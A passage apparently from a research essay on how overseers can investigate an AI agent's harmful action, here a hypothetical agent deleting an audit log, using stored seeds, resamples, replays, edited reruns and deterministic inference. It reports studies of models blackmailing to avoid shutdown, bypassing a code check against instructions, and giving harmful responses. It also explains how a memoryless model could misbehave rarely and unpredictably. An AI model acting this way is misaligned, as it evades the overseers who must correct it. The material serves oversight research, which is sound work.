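Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Alice risks 100 to gain 20 with full trust, but only 25 to gain 10 with the safer banks. Lending half the money would not help, because she would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust. She would then prefer full lending to half lending whenever Bob's rate was above 83.3%, so Bob would lower it back to that level. For the disk-cleaning agent, a developer could keep a hidden backup of the audit log. The backup takes up some of the space the agent frees, but makes deletion far less harmful.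 The agent must not be able to tell whether the backup exists.

Alice could also announce that she will reject any robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time. If Bob believes her, he has no reason to send a 90% robot. But a robot that cooperates 98% of the time would still earn her 17.6, so she would be tempted to break her rule. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues rule out such threats by assuming that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. A developer might be able to make the threat believable by publishing a limit on misbehaviour, if ignoring that limit would damage its reputation.

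The table below compares the outcomes at a simulation cost of 2. The fixed-threshold outcomes assume that Alice always follows her rule when she simulates.

| What Alice can learn or do | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff | How often the robot robs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0 | 0 | Never, as she walks out |
| Learn the action | 17.6 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Learn the odds | 0 | 0 | Never, as she walks out |
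| Learn the odds, with partial trust available | 3.4 | 17.2 | 16% |
| Learn the odds, with a fixed 99% threshold | 16.4 | 20.8 | 1.4% |

Alice therefore gains much more from predicting the action than from knowing the odds if she trusts whenever she expects to benefit. A believable threshold removes most of this difference. A threshold above 99% would remove more of it, but an overseer who must estimate the odds from a limited number of resamples may be unable to tell whether a model meets that threshold.

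### When predicting the action does harm

Giving Alice more information can also make both players worse off. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob can start a profitable business together, after which Bob protects the profits with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends Alice to prison, so she won't try to steal the money. If she could predict Bob's action, she would know the password, so Bob would expect the theft and refuse to start the business. Knowing only the odds does no harm here, because she would learn only that all the passwords are equally likely. In the 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which revealing the odds can benefit both players but predicting the action cannot.

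If a user asks a language model to make up a password, anyone with the weights, the context and the seed may be able to generate the same password. A developer who records seeds should therefore guard them as carefully as the secrets they could reveal.

Prediction can even hurt the player who does the predicting. In another game from the 2023 paper, one player picks up or down and the other picks left or right:

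| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the first player, who chooses up or down. Left is better for the second player in both rows, so without prediction they end up at down and left, with payoffs of 2 and 1. If the first player can predict the second's choice and always makes the best reply, the second can choose right, knowing that the first will foresee this and choose up. The payoffs become 1 and 2, so the first player's ability to predict halves their own payoff. Being predictable lets the second player commit credibly to right, which they could not otherwise do.

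This cannot happen in a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues report that in such games the ability to predict never leaves the simulator worse off in equilibrium or the simulated player better off. The game between an overseer and a model may be nearly zero-sum if the model's goal is to sabotage the overseer's work, but not if the two share some goals.

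### How much randomness unpredictability takes

The value of predicting draws also depends on how many unpredictable draws a player needs. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies a zero-sum game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both play heads and tails with equal probability in every round, so each player needs $n$ random bits for a game of $n$ rounds.

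In a game of $n$ rounds, a player with only $(1-\gamma)n$ random bits can lose an average of $\gamma$ points per round to an opponent who knows the player's method but not the random bits. With 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the opponent can expect to finish 100 points ahead, winning about 550 rounds and losing 450.

In the simplest case, the player uses up all 900 bits in the first 900 rounds. The opponent breaks even in those rounds and then wins the last 100. Spreading the randomness more evenly does not help the player. With two random bits for three rounds, for example, the player might choose among heads-heads-heads, heads-tails-tails, tails-heads-tails and tails-tails-heads. Each round looks like a fair coin toss on its own, but the first two moves determine the third.

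In the general proof, the opponent lists all $2^{900}$ sequences of moves that the player's bits could produce. In each round the opponent bets on the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences, then crosses out every sequence that doesn't match the player's actual move. If the sequences split evenly, the opponent wins nothing on average but eliminates half of them. If they all have the same next move, the opponent eliminates none but is sure to win the point. Budinich and Fortnow combine the two effects in one quantity, the opponent's winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences left. It starts at −900 and rises by at least 1 per round on average, so after 1,000 rounds its average is at least 100. Since the logarithm can't be negative, the opponent's average winnings must also be at least 100.

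*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result to all two-player zero-sum games. In equilibrium, $n$ rounds of such a game require $n$ times as much randomness as one round. This need not hold when the players have some interests in common. In one of the paper's examples, two players gain by cooperating, and either can punish the other for a betrayal. However long the game lasts, they can cooperate without randomising until the last round and then toss one coin each.

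Even where the randomness required grows with the number of rounds, it can be very small for rare misbehaviour. Hubáček and colleagues measure randomness by its *entropy*, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and less for a lopsided choice. A choice with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits. Making that choice independently in 11,000 runs, the total number of tests and uses in the earlier testing game, takes about 123 bits. A model with no memory between runs cannot share one supply of bits among them, but in each run it can toss a coin until it gets either a tail or ten heads in a row, and misbehave only in the second case. This takes fewer than two tosses per run on average. An overseer who makes nearly all of a model's randomness predictable may therefore leave it enough to misbehave unpredictably.

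### Short seeds against limited computing power

No computer could carry out the strategy in Budinich and Fortnow's proof for 900 bits, because it would have to list about $10^{271}$ sequences. A player can therefore use a short random seed to compute a much longer sequence of moves, provided no opponent can find the pattern in reasonable time.

A *cryptographic* pseudorandom generator is designed so that someone who has seen all its output so far, but not the seed, cannot efficiently guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. "Efficiently" means the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if both players are limited to efficient computation, they can come very close to equilibrium with far fewer than $n$ random bits. In long enough games, the square root of $n$ is enough, as is any smaller fixed power of $n$.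 For a million rounds, the square root is 1,000.

Their proof works only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot reverse quickly for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example, since recovering the primes from their product seems to be hard. Budinich and Fortnow show that the small supply of bits is enough if and only if such functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent in a repeated zero-sum game can learn enough about the secret random string from the moves to predict a later move and make the best reply. Hubáček and colleagues guarantee only a small advantage, though, and leave open whether an efficient opponent could win by as much as one with unlimited computing power.

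Nobody has publicly proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November 2026 that the problem was still open and that no AI had publicly broken a widely used encryption algorithm. It also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were withholding major cryptographic results.

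All these guarantees assume that the seed is secret. An overseer who holds the seed can predict every draw, so replacing a weak generator with a strong one does not give the model any private randomness.

An overseer may be able to recover a seed that nobody stored. Suppose the sampler took its seed from a clock that counts milliseconds, which allows only 86.4 million seeds per day. If the overseer knows which generator the sampler used and can recompute the model's probabilities, they can work out the range in which the random number for each logged token must have fallen. A computer can then try every seed and rule out any that gives a number outside one of these ranges. Each choice between two equally likely tokens eliminates about half the remaining seeds, so around 27 such choices would usually leave only the right one. A long, truly random seed makes this search impractical if the generator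 is strong.

### Where the comparison with developers and models is weak

Kovařík and colleagues warn that Bob could give Alice false source code, or change the robot after she has simulated it. A developer who runs the model on its own computers is better placed in this respect, because it controls which weights it simulates and which it deploys.

The games also assume an exact simulation. Numerical rounding on real hardware can break this assumption, as can any difference between the simulated context and the real one. A developer who wants to know what an agent will do with access to a server has to simulate the whole run, including every file and message the agent will read.

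The software can hold a single command until someone has reviewed it, so the developer can see the action without using the seed to predict it. Predicting the draw helps most when the developer must decide whether to trust the agent before it acts and cannot review each command afterwards.

Alice and Bob also know each other's payoffs. Bob can stop at exactly 83.3% only because he knows Alice's. If she lost 1,000 from a theft instead of 100, the threshold would be 98%, and a robot at 83.3% would get nothing. A model that is unsure how much harm its developer will tolerate would have to leave a margin for error, which makes knowing the odds more useful to the developer than it is in the trust game.

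Finally, Bob chooses his robot's odds to exploit Alice, whereas a language model's odds may be an accident of training. In their 2025 paper on testing, Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluations should allow for the possibility that AI systems reason strategically, which doesn't require assuming that they all do. If a robot cooperates 99% of the time whatever Alice does, she can calculate from the odds alone that trusting it will earn her 18.8 on average. Predicting its action would raise this to 19.8 before the cost of simulation, because she could avoid the one theft in a hundred. The extra value is the probability of defection multiplied by the loss it would cause, so predicting the draw can be worthwhile even against a model that isn't strategic, if its rare failures do enough harm.

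## What resamples, replays and edited reruns can show

Once the disk-cleaning agent has deleted the audit log, the overseer needs to interpret the deletion rather than predict the draw. Resamples help measure how likely the deletion was, replays help check that the record of the run is accurate, and edited reruns help find out what led to the deletion. None of these methods directly reveals a motive.

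### How often the action comes back

If the model takes an action with probability $p$ on each run, and each resample has its own independent seed, the chance that $n$ resamples all lack the action is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of the action per run | Chance that 100 resamples show it | Resamples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
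| 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

An overseer who runs 100 resamples of the disk-cleaning agent will usually see no deletion, but this sets only a loose limit on the deletion rate. After $n$ resamples without a deletion, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 resamples and 0.1% for 3,000. The overseer should leave the original deletion out of the count, because it is the only reason they are examining this run. Adding it to 100 clean resamples would suggest a rate of 1%, ten times the true rate.

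Measuring how often an action occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. With 3,000 resamples the overseer expects three deletions, but about 92% of the time the count will be between one and six, which gives estimates from 0.03% to 0.2%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at around a million.

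Resampling a request thousands of times can reveal harmful responses that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and drew 10,000 responses to each request. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random responses, it gave at least one to 74% of them. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic classifier judged the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would report harm for 63% of the requests even if the model never produced any. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the real error rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on that model's responses.

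Angell and colleagues also use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They shift the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered disk-cleaning agent deleted the log half the time, each deletion would count as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a deletion. Fifty deletions in 100 runs would add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 100 runs would give the correct rate of 0.1%. In their experiments, the method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works well only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. The weights are essential because finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*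 (2026) points out.

### Standing out from the alternatives

Even a few resamples can show that an action was unusual. Suppose the agent deleted old logs, but compresses them in all 20 resamples the overseer draws. If the agent had a 50% chance of deleting the logs each time, 20 resamples without a deletion would occur about once in a million times. If the chance were 0.1%, they would occur 98% of the time. The overseer doesn't need to know in advance what sabotage looks like, because the resamples show ordinary ways to do the task and the deletion differs from all of them. In *Ctrl-Z*, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tested comparing suspect actions with resamples as a safeguard and found that it improved detection.

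Comparing an action with its resamples requires grouping actions by what they do, since almost any long command is unique in its exact wording. Harmless actions can also be unusual. If an agent issues 500 commands per run and each has a 1% chance of being odd, about five will be odd. Conversely, an agent that deletes the audit log in half its runs will not stand out from its resamples, although a reviewer who reads the resamples will see the deletions.

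An overseer therefore should not clear a model just because an action failed to recur in resamples. A rare action can still be deliberate, and the deletion looked suspicious partly because the resamples lacked it. More resamples without a deletion only make it look rarer.

### Why frequency cannot separate an accident from a plan

The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action a *mistake* if the system did harm without realising it, and *misalignment* if the system knowingly went against the user's intent. If a system deleted a log out of confusion, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a system that meant to delete it may find a way round the filter.

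Bayes' rule shows how far resampling can settle the matter. Let $p_D$ be the rate of deletion if it was deliberate and $p_A$ the rate if it was an accident. After $k$ deletions in $n$ resamples, the odds that it was deliberate are

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{p_D^{\,k}(1-p_D)^{n-k}}{p_A^{\,k}(1-p_A)^{n-k}}$$

where $P(D)/P(A)$ stands for the odds after the deletion but before any resampling. If both explanations predict a rate of 0.1%, the last fraction equals 1 whatever $k$ and $n$ are. An overseer who started at 1 to 9 will still be at 1 to 9 after a million resamples, with a very precise estimate of the rate.

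The frequency of an action helps distinguish between explanations only if they predict different rates. Suppose the overseer believes that an agent confused by this task would delete the log 5% of the time, and a deliberate saboteur 0.1% of the time. The chance of seeing no deletions in 100 resamples is then 0.6% for a confused agent and 90% for a saboteur. That result would multiply the odds of sabotage by about 153, so odds of 1 to 9 would become about 17 to 1. But this calculation depends on the assumed rates, which the overseer rarely has good grounds for. In the testing game, a strategic model and one with an accidental flaw could both misbehave about once in a thousand runs, and then the frequency would not distinguish them.

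### What an exact replay confirms

If the record contains the right weights, settings, context and seed, a replay should return exactly the same text, at least on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, so a replay can be used to test the record. If someone had replaced the agent's explanation in the log with a more innocent one, the replay would return the original, which would not match the log. If the model was evenly split between two words at 20 points in the text, a false version has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the replay at all of them.

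A replay can match the logged action even if the log is incomplete or falsified. If the logged context lacks a message that changed the probability of deletion only from 0.1% to 0.11%, almost every draw would lead to the same action with or without it. Someone who wanted to frame the model could also try seeds until one led to a deletion, which would take about 1,000 attempts, and then write that seed into the log. To rule this out, the overseer needs a record of the seed that was made before the run and that nobody could change afterwards.

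The overseer can't learn from a replay how often the agent would delete the log, because the agent deletes it every time, whether the deletion had a probability of 0.1% or 99.9%. The draw of 0.9994 comes from the sampler, so it gives no information about the model either. A failed replay is harder to interpret, because someone may have altered the log, or the software may have used different weights, left out an input or rounded a number differently.

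### Reading the probability directly

In simple cases, an overseer with access to the model can skip the resampling. Running the recorded context through the model once gives the probability of every possible next token, including the one that begins the deletion command, and requires no seed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note that if a model must answer with one of two tokens, evaluators can use the tokens' probabilities instead of sampling. For the disk-cleaning agent, a single calculation gives a probability of 0.1%. Estimating that figure to within about 10% of its value would take around 100,000 resamples.

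The overseer calculates the probability of an exact command by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it and adjusted for temperature and truncation. The probability of deleting the log by any means is at least as high, since other commands could also delete it.

A more serious limit is that the reading depends on everything the model has written so far. Suppose the agent reasons in writing before it acts. In 1% of runs it writes that nobody will check the audit records before Monday, and then deletes them 10% of the time. It never deletes them in the other runs. The overall probability of deletion is therefore 10% of 1%, or 0.1%.

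| Where the rerun starts | Probability of deletion | Chance that 100 resamples show it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| After the thought about Monday | 10% | 99.997% |
| After any other reasoning | 0 | 0 |

A direct reading after the recorded reasoning gives 10%, a hundred times the overall rate. Customers who give the agent this task face the overall risk of 0.1%, while 10% is the risk once the agent has started on this line of reasoning. Later readings may be less informative. If the reasoning ends with "I will delete the audit records", the model may give the command a probability of 99.9%, but it has already stated its choice by then.

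The overseer can't get the overall probability of deletion from a single calculation, because that would mean adding up the results for every line of reasoning the model might write. A good compromise is to resample the reasoning and read the probability of deletion at the end of each sample. The overseer then needs only one sample that contains the dangerous thought, and 299 samples give a 95% chance of that, whereas seeing an actual deletion with the same chance would take 2,995. For the same number of samples, the variance of the estimated rate is also about a tenth of what it would be if the overseer counted deletions.

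The method of Liu and colleagues uses the same structure. They define the value of a partial text as the probability that a response beginning with it will end in the rare event. In the example, that value is 0.1% at the start and 10% after the thought about Monday. They pause a batch of responses at intervals, copy those that look likely to lead to the event, and thin out the others. Suppose the overseer pauses 1,000 runs after the reasoning and finds ten with the dangerous thought. The overseer replaces each of the ten with 50 copies, keeps 500 of the other runs to represent all 990, and lets the resulting 1,000 continue. About 50 copies delete the log, and each counts as a fiftieth of a run, so the estimate is one run in 1,000. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to judge which texts look likely to lead to the event, and they prove that the estimate is right on average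 even if this judgement is poor. However, copying cannot help if none of the 1,000 runs contains the thought.

Resampling from successive points can also show where in the reasoning the danger arose. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four models in a fictional scenario where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee. They took 20 runs per model that ended in blackmail and resampled each one 100 times from every sentence. Sentences that formed a plan had a comparatively large effect on the outcome, while those about self-preservation had almost none. This suggests that the most alarming lines in a record are not necessarily the ones that led to the act.

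The reasoning may also have no single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved growing portions of the model's reasoning from those cases into a prompt without the hint. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they moved more sentences.

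### Changing one fact and keeping the draw

To find out whether the note about weekends mattered, the overseer can remove it and compare the rates of deletion. Let $X$ be 1 if the agent deletes the log in a run with the note and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be the same for a run without it. The average of $X-Y$ over many pairs of runs estimates the effect of the note, and its precision depends on the variance

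$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Common Random Numbers*, explain that the two versions of the system determine the variance of each version's results, while the experimenter can influence the covariance between them. With independent seeds, the covariance is zero. If both runs in a pair share a seed, chance tends to push their results in the same direction, so the covariance is usually positive and the variance of the difference between the results falls. Each pair still needs a new seed.

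Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, with only two possible actions and suitable samplers, coupled runs that take an action with probabilities $p$ and $q$ differ with probability $|p-q|$, and that when they differ, the run with the higher probability is always the one that takes the action. The variance of the difference is then exactly $|p-q|-(p-q)^2$, compared with $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$ for independent draws.

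| Rate with the note | Rate without it | Saving in runs from sharing seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 18% |

Sharing seeds therefore saves the most sampling when the edit makes little difference. If removing the note nearly eliminates the deletions, the overseer still has to wait for deletions to occur with the note in place, and sharing seeds barely shortens that wait.

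Corvelo Benz and colleagues used the technique to compare different models on the same questions. Compared with independent sampling, it needed 40% fewer samples for two Llama models of different sizes, up to 75% fewer for very similar models, and about as many for very different ones.

The choice of sampler matters when there are more than two options. Suppose the agent asks the user for advice with probability 20%, compresses logs with 60% and deletes records with 20%, in that order on the line from 0 to 1. A draw of 0.78 falls between 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent compresses. If an edit then rules out asking, the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75% and 25%. With the running-total method, the same draw is now above the 0.75 boundary and selects deletion, even though deletion is still only a third as likely as compression.

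The Gumbel-max trick avoids this if the edited rerun reuses the random number that the sampler added to each token's log probability. Ruling out the question raises the other two log probabilities by the same amount, so the sampler still picks compression. In general, another token can displace the original only if the edit multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original's. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, samples this way by default, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues.

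The example also shows why it is hard to say what the agent would have done in this particular run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) points out that two samplers can produce outputs with identical probabilities and still give different answers to such a question. An investigator therefore has to use the deployed software's sampling method, and the answer depends partly on that software, not only on the model.

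Within that limit, a stored seed lets the overseer determine whether this deletion would have happened without the note, which resampling cannot do. With the note removed and the same draw of 0.9994, the agent compresses the logs, so the deletion would not have happened. Without the seed, the overseer knows only that the draw lay between 0.999 and 1. Nine-tenths of that range leads to compression after the edit, so there is a 90% probability that removing the note would have prevented the deletion. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of inference to whole texts by working out random numbers that could have produced them.

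### When the texts drift apart

Coupling works token by token, and it weakens as soon as the two runs differ, because the model then computes its probabilities from different contexts. An extra word also shifts which random number is used for each token, so the number that originally decided between compression and deletion may now select the word before that decision. If two texts have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, they have a 37% chance of still being identical after 100 tokens and a 0.004% chance after 1,000.

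Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the original random numbers. The new story followed the old one almost word for word until the captain sighted the island she had been looking for. Lyra then loses her treasure, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. But across 4,000 shorter texts in which they replaced a random token, reusing the random numbers kept the continuation closer to the original than drawing fresh ones did.

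Once the texts have nothing in common, the covariance is close to zero and shared seeds work no better than independent ones. Coupling is therefore least useful for agents that reason at length, where nobody can read the probabilities of the outcomes directly. It is most exact for a single choice between two tokens, but there the overseer could simply read both probabilities. A single edited rerun of a long run can also mislead, because the ending may have changed for reasons that have little to do with the fact the overseer edited.

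Starting the rerun later keeps its output the same as the original's for longer, but changes which effects of the note it measures. If the overseer removes the note and lets the agent reason afresh, the result includes every effect of the note, including those that work through the reasoning. Keeping the recorded reasoning limits the result to the note's direct effect on the final choice, and the agent may then be reading its own comments on a note that is no longer there.

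Rewriting the reasoning by hand causes a similar problem. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning in their blackmail scenario, and these changed the rate of blackmail only slightly and inconsistently. They also resampled from the same point to find sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself. Those sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. An overseer who tried only the handwritten version might wrongly conclude that doubt makes no difference.

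### From a changed rate to a motive

With the seed fixed, luck can't explain a difference between runs, but the edit may change more than one thing. For example, a note that nobody reviews the audit records at weekends implies that a deletion would go unnoticed until Monday, but it also suggests that the records don't matter much. Removing the note could therefore make both a confused agent and a deceptive one delete the records less often. The overseer could instead replace it with a note that nobody has used the records for years but that an alarm reports any deletion at once. An agent that thought the records worthless should then go on deleting them, while one that counted on escaping notice should stop. Even this edit changes more than one thing, since an alarm suggests that somebody values the records.

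The effect of one fact can also depend on which others are present. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email. According to a file the model could read, the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors, or otherwise blew the whistle, in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, but the rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several other concerns as well. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% after several of the other concerns had been removed. An investigator who tests one fact at a time could miss such an effect.

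Two explanations of a behaviour may predict the same rate in the original context but different rates after an edit, so edited reruns can help tell them apart when counting recurrences cannot. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the model's reasoning for possible explanations and then editing the environment to test them. In one of its cases, described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a program, but an automatic check blocked the commit until a large number of existing errors were fixed. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort.

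The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but it didn't. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but cautioned that the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

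## How exactly a run can be reproduced

A replay reproduces the original text only if the computer calculates the same probabilities again, which ordinary serving software does not guarantee. The seed fixes the draw of 0.9994 that led the disk-cleaning agent to delete the audit log, but the boundary between compression and deletion depends on the calculated probabilities. These can vary slightly from run to run, so the same draw could select compression in a replay.

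### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Developers commonly run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, gives the same answer in both orders here, but the order still changes its answer for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

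A graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of numbers for every token. It splits the additions among parallel units in a way that depends on the amount of work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. When the GPU has one request to process, one unit adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and the GPU combines the results. When it has four requests, each unit takes a whole request and adds its numbers from left to right. Servers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, so the order of addition for one request can depend on how many others are running. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs.

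Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying server load is the main reason repeated runs give different results, and that it affects other kinds of processor as well as GPUs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Parallel computing alone does not cause the differences. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

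A request can also receive the wrong random numbers. If a server keeps one generator for each place in the batch, a request that moves to another place continues with a different sequence. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by attaching the generator's state to the request.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Rounding changes a token only when the top candidates have similar probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

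When the sampler draws at random, rounding changes the outcome only if the draw lands between the boundary's old and new positions. If rounding raised the probability of deleting the audit log from 0.1% to 0.11%, it would change the action for one draw in 10,000. The recorded draw of 0.9994 would still select deletion.

A single changed token alters the context for every later token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. The two versions of a 512-token answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost at once.

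Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used greedy decoding, so none of the differences came from random sampling. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

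| Number format | Accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) | Answer length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 139 |

AIME'24 has only 30 mathematics problems, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by more than three points. Comparing the texts gives clearer evidence. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the text of over 90% of the answers differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that answered without long reasoning varied much less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 1.7 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in length.

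FP32 doubles the memory and time the model needs, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. More precise arithmetic makes differences rarer, but only a fixed order of operations can eliminate them.

### Fixing the order of addition

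*Batch-invariant* computation splits and adds the numbers in the same way whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab introduced it for language models, and vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, now offer it as an option. It is slow because it can't use the fastest split for each batch. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with much larger models in vLLM.

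CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps the fast arithmetic and fixes the size of the batch instead. It processes each user's prompt alone. When it generates the answers, it fills empty places with dummy tokens so that the GPU always processes a batch of 256. When the batch size is fixed, most of the GPU's routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, and CoRun restricts the few that do not. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits busy servers, because with a single request running, filling more than 64 places made CoRun slower than batch-invariant computation.

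Zhao and colleagues prove that, on fixed hardware and software, a request's output does not depend on the other requests. Their direct test was small, with 32 prompts for each of three models and at most eight tokens per answer, but every token and its probability matched.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42 uses the fast arithmetic to generate a few tokens and then checks them in a fixed order. With a window of four tokens, it works as follows:

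1. The server computes the first token from the prompt in a way that does not depend on other requests.
2. It generates three more tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is running, and holds them back from the user.
3. It runs the model over all four tokens at once. This block always has the same size, so the order of addition is always the same.
4. It compares the tokens chosen in this check with the three it held back. If all three match, it releases them, along with a fourth that the check has produced.
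5. If one does not match, the server releases the tokens before it and the check's own choice at that point. It discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces the intermediate results it stored during fast generation with those from the check. Otherwise, small errors in the fast-generation results could change later tokens even though the current ones match. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck.

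A larger window lowers the overhead of checking each token but wastes more work after a mismatch. Gond and colleagues found that the server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46% with a window of 256. They therefore check short windows from several requests together. With eight windows of 64 tokens, recomputation never exceeded 11%.

LLM-42 can also guarantee reproducible output for some requests and not others. With 11 requests running, one of which needed the guarantee, it generated 911 tokens per second. SGLang generated 931 with no guarantee and 415 in its deterministic mode, which slows the whole batch. This selectivity is more useful for planned tests than for investigating rare incidents, because nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong. A developer could make every run reproducible for agents capable of serious damage.

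### Specifying the whole serving system

Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in chunks of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system. For a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores and identical tokens at every position that both reach, even if one run stops earlier.

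They then checked existing software against this definition on one H200 GPU. For Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. For Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind. The table shows how many pairs of runs gave identical scores for Gemma when both programs used FlashAttention 3, a common GPU routine.

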